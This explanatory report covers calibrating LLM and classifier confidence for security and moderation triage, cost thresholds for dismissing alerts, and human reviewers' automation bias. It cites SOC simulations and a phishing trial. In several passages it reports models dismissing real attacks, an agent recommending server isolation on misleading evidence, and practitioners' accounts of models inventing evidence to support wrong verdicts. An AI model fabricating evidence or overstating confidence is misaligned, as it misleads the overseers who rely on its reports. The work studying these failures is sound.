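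These scores usually describe confidence in the verdict, so the software has to convert them into the probability of a threat. With two possible verdicts, "benign" at 0.9 means a 10% chance of a threat.

Researchers disagree about which source of confidence scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated scores did better than token probabilities, one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and one in which agreement did better than stated scores. It also found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers. According to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), stated scores usually do worse than token probabilities for models trained with reinforcement learning. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a test on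 yes/no questions about cause and effect, agreement had the lowest average error, but its advantage varied between datasets. A security team therefore has to compare the sources on its own items.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequency. Suppose that a classifier gives each of 1,000 alerts one of three probabilities of being a real threat, and analysts then investigate them all:

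| Stated probability of a threat | Alerts | Real threats | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The classifier is well calibrated at 5% but overstates the danger at 50% and 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and actual frequency across groups of items with similar scores, weighted by group size. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a comparison of phishing filters, uses ten groups. With the three groups here, the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05.

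The Brier score measures the error on each item. If *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of a threat, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a real threat and 0 for a harmless item, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The Brier score averages the squared differences between the classifier's confidence scores and the outcomes, counted as 1 for a real threat and 0 for a harmless item, so lower is better. A real threat with a confidence score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while a harmless item with the same score adds 0.81, so confident errors count most. Exaggerating confidence also makes the expected result worse. If the true probability of a threat is *p* and the classifier's confidence score is *q*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* = *p*.

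The classifier's Brier score on the 1,000 alerts is 0.096. Whether that is good depends on the base rate. A program that gave every alert the average probability of 13% would score 0.113, so the classifier is only slightly better. A program that always gave 50% would score 0.25. If one item in 10,000 were a threat, a program that always gave a probability of zero would score 0.0001, which would be as misleading as its 99.99% accuracy.

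### How well calibrated the models are

The stated confidences of the two Gemini models in Canale's simulation had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. The model that scored 0.25 did no better by this measure than a program that always stated 50%. Ordinary software can also produce poorly calibrated scores. Canale's two methods for merging weak signals into alerts scored 0.24 and 0.10, and he warns that their risk figures rank alerts but aren't probabilities.

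Content moderation gives similar results. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a language model on 142,658 comments without training it for the task. When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of human raters called it toxic. On ordinary traffic the ECE was 0.33. Isotonic recalibration reduced it to 0.13, which is still an average gap of 13 percentage points. This method uses labelled examples to replace each score with the frequency observed for similar scores, without reversing the order of any two items.

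A classifier can also be dangerous despite a low average calibration error. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the calibration of several open models as moderators, taking confidence from token probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.368, and OLMo-2-7B had the lowest, 0.127, but OLMo also missed more harmful content than any other model. Llama flagged too much, and its ECE was 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones. An organisation worried about missed threats would need separate figures for threats and harmless items. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model in this test, although the models could only choose a whole number from 1 to 10.

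Training can make a confidence score uninformative. Canale's small fine-tuned models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that figure. He recommends leaving the score out of the training examples and calculating it from the verdict token's probability, calibrated on alerts not used in training, but he didn't test this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training aimed at calibration improved the Brier score of token probabilities on unfamiliar kinds of question from 31.2 to 22.8, apparently in hundredths. That is only slightly better than the 25 that a constant 50% would give.

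### When a dismissal is worth the risk

Once a system has a calibrated probability *p* that an item is a threat, it can compare the expected costs of its two options. Let *R* be the cost of a review and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Sending the item to a person costs *R*, assuming that the person recognises any threat. Dismissing it costs nothing if it is harmless and *M* if it is a threat, so the expected cost is *pM*. Dismissal is cheaper when *pM* < *R*, or

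*p* < *R* / *M*

Suppose that a review takes 20 minutes and the organisation considers a missed threat as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of work, about four weeks for one person. The system should then dismiss an item only if its chance of being a threat is below 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. If reviewers recognised only 80% of threats, a review would prevent less harm, and this limit would rise to 0.25%.

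*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different limit, *R* / (*R* + *M*), because it counts the cost of a review only when the alert is harmless. The two formulas give similar limits when a miss costs much more than a review. If a miss costs ten times as much, the limit is 9.1% instead of 10%. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the effect of the 9.1% limit on a public set of network records, using two traditional classifiers and no LLMs or human analysts. For the simpler classifier, recalibrating the scores and lowering the limit from 50% to 9.1% cut missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 but raised false positives from 12,959 to 20,396.

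The rule can justify reviewing flags that are almost all false. In the message service with 10 threats among 100,000 messages, just under 1% of flags were real, well above the 0.2% limit. At 20 minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 2,100 minutes for each threat they found, compared with the 10,000 minutes assigned to a miss. The rule would not justify reading every message, because only 0.01% of them are threats. *M* is the hardest input to settle, because few people would agree on how many minutes to assign to a missed attack on a school.

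### Why a 0.2% limit needs a very good score

A typical LLM score is too coarse for such a limit. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each email was phishing. Across the whole collection, Claude gave only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o gave 10. Their lowest values above zero were 0.05 and 0.1, respectively. A smaller language model trained for the task produced 1,176 values, though having more values doesn't by itself make a score accurate.

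An organisation could dismiss only the items with a score of zero, but it would need to know how many threats were among them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of them were threats, reviewers would have to check about 1,500 of them at random and find no threats. At 20 minutes per item, this would take 500 hours.

Canale's basic system closed an alert at a confidence of 0.7. Even if its confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, that threshold would allow a 30% chance of an attack. Raising it to 0.9 would still allow a 10% chance, which is 50 times the limit in the example.

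Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 10% is accurate on a test set where 18% of alerts are attacks, as in ALERT-BENCH. If only one alert in 1,000 is an attack in daily use, and attacks and harmless alerts otherwise look the same as in the test set, the probability of an attack at that score falls to about 0.05% by Bayes' rule. An alert that needed a review in the test would fall below the 0.2% limit. A team that calibrates its scores on a sample where attacks are more common than in daily use has to make this correction, and repeat it if the base rate changes.

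### Putting the costs into the model

One alternative is to train the model itself to weigh wrong dismissals against unnecessary reviews. Canale's reinforcement learning did this unintentionally. The 40% limit in its reward made a wrong dismissal count as only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review, since 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4.

Canale then raised the penalty for dismissing an attack from one point to five, which moved the limit to about 15%. On attack types left out of training, wrong dismissals fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of training runs but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. He attributes the weak effect partly to the training method, GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same alert. If a group contains only dismissals and reviews, rescaling the scores cancels the size of the penalty. A single dismissal grouped with seven reviews gets a relative score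 of −2.47 whether the penalty is one point or five.

Telling the model about the costs may not work either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of exam-style problems, including mathematics and science questions. The models did not leave more questions unanswered, although their confidence scores remained as well calibrated as before. Security alerts are a different task, but the result is a reason to apply the cost rule in ordinary software outside the model.

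### Thresholds and other ways to route items

The most direct design is a threshold in that software. Canale tested one that let the model dismiss an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, the smaller Gemini model, this rule recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that the model had hidden from analysts. False positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

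Over the day and a half of the test, analysts would review about seven more false alarms and recover six attacks, which is worthwhile under the cost rule. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the false alarms stayed the same, each recovered attack would take about 115 extra reviews, or 2,300 minutes. The gate still lost 11 attacks, and its confidence requirement had no effect on the fine-tuned models that always stated 0.9.

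A team with limited time may instead review a fixed number of items a day, starting with the highest scores. This requires a good ranking but not calibrated probabilities. Coarse scores are a problem here too. If 300 messages all score 0.9 and reviewers have time for 50, the score doesn't help them choose. A threshold set using data from some companies may not keep the workload to the intended level at others. Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies to allow ten false positives a day, then applied them to seven others. For most of his better detection methods, between two and four of the seven had more than ten false positives a day.

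Some systems let the model answer "uncertain" and send those items to a person. Eilertsen and colleagues told their models to answer "malicious" or "benign" only when confidence was high, and argue that extra uncertain verdicts are better than wrong ones. The drawback is that what counts as uncertain depends on the model, and the four models differed widely in how often they gave that answer. Separate software can instead choose which items go to a person. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a layer that runs after any classifier, without changing it, and withholds automatic decisions.

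A system can also require stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, as Tsegai and colleagues do in AIDA. This approach doesn't need a calibrated confidence score, but a language model still judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Sending severe cases to people first

A fixed policy can take the most serious decisions away from the model. In the complete system that Canale recommends, analysts directly receive rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model assesses only the rest, and it can dismiss an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. A service that screens messages could similarly send a person every message that names a weapon and a school.

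Canale ran this system on three simulated companies with 209 attacks. Its detection stage found 127 of them. The policy sent 102 of those to analysts whatever the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on the model. The table compares different models in that position, with one row for Gemini 4 without the policy or the gate:

| Model | Attacks that reached analysts | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
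|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4, free to dismiss any alert | 59% | 3.3 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 60% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one round of training | 54% | 2.2 | 15 |
| Small model, two rounds of training | 61% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 4, three new companies | 57% | 5.8 | 4 |

Gemini 4 removed two thirds of the false positives. It had only 25 attacks left to judge, so its true loss rate could still be about 11%. It did lose four attacks on the three companies that Canale generated after fixing the design.

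Applying the policy before the model ran changed none of the decisions, because the gate already stopped the model from dismissing high-risk alerts. It did save 19% of the model calls and get those alerts to analysts sooner. Better detection before the model made a much larger difference. On one simulated company, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it received alerts from the simpler merging method, and 67% in the complete system, which also follows links between people, devices and programs. Both setups produced 3.3 false positives a day.

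No routing rule can help with an attack that never produces an alert. The system found 88% of attacks from the 16 types Canale had used to tune the detection rules, but only 17% of attacks from the ten types he had held out. Gemini 4 changed neither figure. The overall rate of 61% therefore depends on the mix of familiar and new attacks. The simulation contained about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees. A real organisation would face far fewer, so 5.8 false positives a day would be a much larger share of what its analysts see.

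### Acting without a review

Some systems act on a verdict before anyone has seen it, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm of isolating a harmless target, and *D* the harm a real attack does while the alert waits for review. Automatic action is worthwhile when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*). If a wrongful isolation is four times as harmful as the delay, the system should act only when *p* is above 80%.

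Canale simulated both approaches on 73 attacks. In the automatic version, a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolated the target immediately, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person:

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
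| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast as human review but stopped roughly half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The two median times also cover different sets of attacks, which may explain part of the difference in speed. Canale gave the simulated reviewers realistic delays but describes no reviewer errors, so the results for human review may be too favourable.

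Of the 16 automatic actions a day, 2 hit harmless targets, such as an engineer responding to an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 out of 14, so about one action in eleven was still wrong. Canale would limit automatic action to cases where confidence is high and a mistaken isolation would do little damage.

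## How reliable human reviewers are

Many organisations have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it. Reviewers make the same two kinds of mistake as the model. To estimate the effect of review, it helps to treat the reviewer as a second classifier that sees only what the model flagged.

### Two classifiers in a row

In the earlier example of a service with 10 real threats among 100,000 messages a day, the classifier flags 9.5 of the threats and 1,000 harmless messages. Suppose that a reviewer confirms 90% of the real threats and 5% of the false ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, the two recalls multiply, and so do the two false-positive rates:

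combined recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

combined false-positive rate = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

The organisation would act on about 8.6 real threats and 50 harmless messages a day. Review would raise precision from 0.94% to about 15%, but six in seven actions would still be against an innocent person. The reviewer would also reject about one real threat a day, twice as many as the model missed. For half of the actions to be justified, the reviewer would have to confirm no more than about 0.9% of the false flags.

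It is optimistic to assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. A reviewer who would misjudge 5% of ordinary harmless messages will probably misjudge more of the flagged ones, because the model has picked out the messages that look most like threats. If the reviewer misjudged 20% of the harmless messages that were flagged, the organisation would act on 200 harmless messages a day, and 4% of the messages it acted on would be real threats. The reviewer and the model may also make the same mistake because both rely on the same incomplete transcript.

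A model's error can also help cause a reviewer's error when the reviewer reads the model's summary before the message. A reviewer who first reads the summary "student threatens to kill a classmate" will read the message with that interpretation in mind, and may stop looking once something fits it. If the reviewer always agreed with the model, human review would add cost without changing any decisions.

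### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the machine did not point out. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by confirming a false flag, and the second by failing to catch an attack that the model wrongly dismissed.

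The most direct measurement of reviewer reliability in security comes from Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email. A third group received the emails in the agent's order, with those it had classified as malicious first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

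The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification borrowed from another email. Each analyst's queue of 25 contained one attack that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew roughly how often to trust them, because Bono had told them that 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The table shows how often the analysts were wrong:

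| Type of email | Emails per queue | Wrong, without the agent | Wrong, with its verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent right | 4 | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, agent right | 19 | 35% | 14% |
| Attack, agent wrong | 1 | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 1 | 48% | 54% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed, but correct verdicts prevented many false alarms. The agent called 20 emails in each queue harmless. Seeing those verdicts led each analyst to raise about four fewer false alarms and miss about 0.3 more attacks, or one extra miss for every 14 false alarms avoided.

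Trusting the agent was therefore sensible for these analysts, who earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. It would be a bad policy for a security operations centre that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm, if one in 20 of its agent's dismissals were wrong, as they were here. If wrong dismissals were much rarer, trusting the agent would prevent more false alarms for each additional missed attack.

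Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the difference between 48% and 54% was not statistically significant. But each analyst judged only one such email. With so few judgments, the true effect could range from a 13-point fall in errors to a 25-point rise.

When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, about half of the analysts (54%) also called it malicious, compared with the 5% assumed in the worked example. At 54%, the message service would act on 540 harmless messages a day. The rate may not be as high in other settings, because the scoring encouraged suspicion and the five emails used for this test seem to have been harder than most, but it suggests that 5% is optimistic.

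Earlier research is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing their own kind of work, and all four studies that found no bias tested such experts. But lack of motivation can't fully explain the bias, because Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar job for performance-based pay, and a wrong "harmless" verdict still had a large effect on them.

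Reviewers can also differ in how readily they follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. On easy cases where the advice was wrong, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public did, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The comparison doesn't show whether training or the selection of cadets explains the gap.

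### Rare threats are easier to miss

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested this effect with email attacks. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically with the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

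Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which better automatic filters leave fewer attacks for people to see, which makes people worse at recognising the ones that get through. A classifier that flags messages for review has the opposite effect, because threats make up a larger share of what reviewers see. In the worked example, the share rises from one in 10,000 messages to about one in 100 flags. However, participants in the email experiment did worst at that rate. A more precise classifier would raise the share further, which might also improve reviewers' recall.

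The effect casts doubt on recall figures from tests in which threats are common. In Bono's trial, attacks made up 20% of each queue, and analysts without the agent still missed more than one in six of them. He argues that the high rate should not have affected his results much, provided that it did not greatly change what the analysts expected. Sawyer and Hancock's experiment suggests that analysts might have missed a larger share of the attacks if the rate had been 1%.

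### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues define it through three quantities that an organisation can measure: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts treat as malicious, and the loss of accuracy during a shift. If *Q*(*t*) is an analyst's accuracy after *t* hours, the loss is

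Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

An analyst whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% over a shift has lost 15 percentage points. Ndichu and colleagues use the term alert fatigue when any of three measures exceeds what the organisation can tolerate.

The best-known evidence, a study by Alahmadi and colleagues, is about perceptions. SOC practitioners described the effect of long runs of false positives on the quality of their decisions, but the study did not measure how many threats they missed as a result. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope with false positives by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming the list for high severity ratings, or relying on the tool's own score. All of these save time, but each could help an intruder who sets off only low-severity alerts.

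Researchers don't all agree that false positives do much harm. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which Kokulu and colleagues argued that false positives did not significantly affect how the SOCs they examined operated. To settle whether fatigue matters, researchers would need to give the same analysts alerts with known answers at the start and end of their shifts. Bono's trial used a queue of 25 emails, which is too short to show what happens after several hours. Fatigue is a plausible cause of missed threats, but the size of its effect is less certain than that of automation bias.

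### Explanations that persuade

A model's explanation can help a reviewer find the relevant evidence, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check "The login came from an address that the same employee used yesterday" against the log, but "The behaviour is consistent with normal administration" gives them almost nothing to check.

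A justification may need little content to mislead analysts. For example, Bono paired an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message with a false verdict and the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email, after making sure that no detail obviously conflicted with the attack. Analysts missed 46% of the attacks presented this way. The verdict and the explanation always appeared together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from each.

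A reviewer who goes back to the evidence can change a model's verdict. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes an alert at a university security operations center for a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. An LLM agent took the matching rule and the sender's bad reputation as strong evidence, called the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the web server. The analyst then told the agent to examine the traffic. The request was for an ordinary image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and the rule had matched the word "reverse". The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

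The first report had looked complete, with a verdict, evidence and recommendations. A reviewer who checked only whether its conclusion followed from its evidence could easily have approved it.

### When people and models do worse together

Despite automation bias, a person with a model may still do better than a person alone, because good advice may help more often than bad advice hurts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

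People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger on tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as triage does (*g* = −0.27). Which side was stronger mattered most. The combination outperformed both where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

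One set of experiments in their data shows this pattern with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI, while people who are barely better than chance overrule it in the wrong cases. So the value of a review depends on what information the reviewer has that the model lacks. An analyst who knows that the finance team runs a strange script every quarter has such information, but a contractor who reads the same three lines as the model may not.

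Most of those experiments predate the wide use of LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also linked to larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Both links are exploratory and may reflect other differences between the studies. AI agents also searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

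Neither average is a reason to stop reviewing flags. The experiments mostly had people judge the same items as the AI and gave one score for overall performance. In the worked example, the reviewer sees only the flagged messages. Without that review, the organisation would act on 1,000 harmless messages a day instead of 50, so review greatly improves precision, although it lowers recall somewhat. The meta-analyses are more relevant when a reviewer can both dismiss the model's flags and add new ones. In that case, the organisation should measure whether the reviewer's changes improve the results.

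### Analysts who use language models

Researchers report from several field tests that analysts work faster with an LLM's help. Banstola and colleagues worked as entry-level analysts in the university SOC and built an assistant around gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model that ran on local computers. It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a report. They then processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. They were faster with the assistant on seven tickets and put the average time saving at about 40%. Their published times total 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the assistant, a saving of 36%.

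Familiarity with the tickets strongly affected review times. The assistant appeared to save 56% of the time on the four tickets the testers first reviewed by hand, but only 4% on the four they first reviewed with the assistant, partly because one of those needed a lot of manual decoding the first time. Alternating the order helps balance this effect, but the test covered only eight tickets, and only the tool's builders tested it. They did not measure accuracy beyond describing individual cases, so the test can't show whether the faster reviews were as reliable.

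Microsoft's trials are larger. Ndichu and colleagues describe one in which 149 novices using Security Copilot, the company's LLM assistant, worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. In Bono's trial, analysts using an agent that labelled emails as malicious or harmless found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as those without it. Most of that gain came from skipping the emails the agent had labelled harmless, rather than from judging the rest better. Bono calculated the gain by combining the analysts' answers on the emails labelled malicious with the agent's labels for the others.

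The widely quoted 77% improvement in F1 score from the same trial applies only if the agent makes no errors. When Bono assumed 80% precision and recall for the agent, the improvement was 48%. Precision rose from 42% to 88%, while recall was 70% with the agent and 79% without it, but the difference in recall was not significant after adjustment for experience. Microsoft tested its own product in both trials. Even so, the second result is reasonable evidence that an imperfect agent can remove a lot of wasted work, though it gives no reason to expect fewer missed attacks.

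Practitioners' own accounts fit this pattern. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about LLM tools from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. They counted positive and negative opinions on several aspects of the tools:

| Aspect | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
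| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |

Many of these people used the tools despite not trusting them. Of 373 posts that discussed adoption, 200 described active use. One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two, but that the team did not let the model take any action. Others let a model close noisy, low-impact alerts by itself. Only five posts described letting a model handle whole classes of routine work without a person involved.

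Checking a model's output can use up the time it saves. One practitioner complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents, and others reported models inventing evidence that supported a wrong conclusion. People had adopted models for writing scripts and reports more often than for triage. Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts prefer tasks that let them keep control and easily verify the output. The researchers could not confirm the posters' jobs, and Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than other practitioners are.

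According to the same study, analysts learn to recognise attacks by doing the routine triage that LLMs are now taking over. If fewer people get that experience, fewer will be able to tell when a model is wrong in the long term. Based on the 2024 meta-analysis, that would also make it less useful to combine a person with a model.

### Remedies for reviewer error

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the model's verdict is the remedy with the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. The gap in Bono's trial between 46% and 17% gives a rough idea of how many misses this could prevent in security. It won't prevent every miss, because people can still change their minds after seeing the verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than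 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent.

Hiding the verdict completely would also deprive reviewers of good advice. In Bono's trial, analysts without the agent wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that it had judged correctly, compared with 14% for those who saw its verdict. A compromise is to record the reviewer's first judgment before showing the model's, then send disagreements to someone else. The software can log every change of mind, as the researchers did in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026). Comparing those changes with what investigators later find would show whether the model's explanations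 improve decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Review software that lets people confirm a flag with one click but requires a written reason to reject it could therefore lead them to confirm more false flags. This design is easy to change, for example by asking for a short reason in both cases.

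**Seeded test cases.** An organisation can add items with known answers to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Bono's invented errors worked this way and revealed a weakness that would not have shown up in ordinary records. Seeding also makes threats less rare. Adding 50 realistic test threats to the 1,010 daily flags in the example would raise the share of threats from about 1% to almost 6%. Sawyer and Hancock's results suggest that reviewers would then notice more of the real threats, although their experiment did not test seeding.

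Fifty cases give only a rough measurement, since reviewers who caught 45 of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 78% to 97%. A month of testing would narrow that range considerably, but writing enough new and believable threats is hard, and cases that reviewers recognise as tests measure very little. The test should include wrong dismissals as well as wrong flags, because the two led to very different behaviour in Bono's trial. The organisation must also remove every invented threat before anyone calls the police.

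**Two independent readers.** The trials above tested individual reviewers, so the argument for a second one rests mainly on arithmetic. With two readers who each confirm 90% of real threats and 5% of false ones, the effect depends on how the organisation combines their answers:

| Rule | Real threats acted on (of 10) | Harmless messages acted on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
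| Either of two can confirm | 9.4 | 98 | 9% |
| Both must confirm | 7.7 | 2.5 | 75% |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 9.2 | 7.3 | 56% |

The last rule improves on a single reader in both respects. It doubles the reading and adds about 97 third opinions a day.

These figures assume that the readers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 2% of the harmless flags would mislead anyone, perhaps because the transcript omits the joke, and that each reader's other errors are independent. Each reader alone would still confirm 5% of the harmless flags, but the rule with a third reader would lead to action on about 23 harmless messages instead of seven, and precision would fall to 29%. The second reader should therefore not see the first one's decision or the model's summary, and should ideally have the original recording or logs.

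**Limits on workload.** Limiting how many items reviewers read per shift gives them more time for each, but leaves some items unread. Suppose that reviewers recognise 60% of real threats when they rush and 90% when they read carefully. If they rushed through all the flags in the example, they would find 5.7 threats a day. If they carefully read a random half, they would find 4.3. If the model ranked the flags well enough to put 80% of the threats in the top half, reviewers who read that half carefully would find 6.8.

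Limiting how many alerts each reviewer reads helps only if the alerts are ranked well or the organisation hires enough people to read everything. Ndichu and colleagues review several methods for scheduling alerts around analysts' capacity, but researchers tested most of them in simulations that simplify how analysts work. An organisation could choose a limit by comparing how many seeded threats its reviewers catch on busy and quiet days.

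## What a person must check before acting on a flag

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can misjudge a flag by reading only the model's summary. Each of the eight checks below guards against a particular error, but they aren't an official standard. The first few are quick and are often enough to resolve the flag, while the later ones need more judgement.

1. **Open the original message, recording or log.** This catches misheard words, cut-off sentences and summaries that leave out an "if". A reviewer who does this before reading the model's reasons is also less exposed to automation bias.
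2. **Read the exact words and establish who produced them.** This catches quotations, shared accounts and reports of someone else's threat. In a security alert, the reviewer should separate what the system recorded, such as the time, from text that an intruder could have typed.
3. **Read what came before and after.** This catches jokes, games and fiction. It also catches real threats whose target or date appears in another message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar step, in which reviewers look at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.
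4. **Look up each piece of evidence that the model cites.** The evidence has to exist, and it also has to support the verdict. Canale's models cited only real events and still dismissed many attacks.
5. **Find out what the model searched and what it didn't.** This catches empty searches treated as proof of harmlessness. A search may find nothing because it covered the wrong hour or because nobody kept the log.
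6. **Write down the best harmless explanation and test it.** This catches false positives that survive because the reviewer looked only for confirmation. The test should use a source that the suspect can't edit. Before dismissing a flag, the reviewer should do the reverse and test the most plausible harmful explanation.
7. **Judge severity, credibility and urgency separately.** Severity is how bad the harm would be, credibility is how likely the person is to attempt it and be capable of it, and urgency is how soon it could happen. A single score hides the difference between a bored child's bomb threat, which is severe but not credible, and a stalker's plan for next spring, which may be severe and credible but not urgent.
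8. **Ask whether the action can be undone.** This check doesn't catch an error, but it limits the damage from any error that the other seven missed.

### A flagged message

Suppose a school's monitoring software flags a message on a Friday afternoon. The model labels it a "threat" with a confidence of 0.9 and summarizes it as "Student plans to kill a classmate on Monday and mentions a knife."

A reviewer should read the flagged message itself, because a model's summary can mistake a report of a threat for a threat. For example, a girl might write "he says hes going to kill him on monday" to report what someone else said. If the summary attributed the threat to her, a reviewer who trusted it might send the police to her home.

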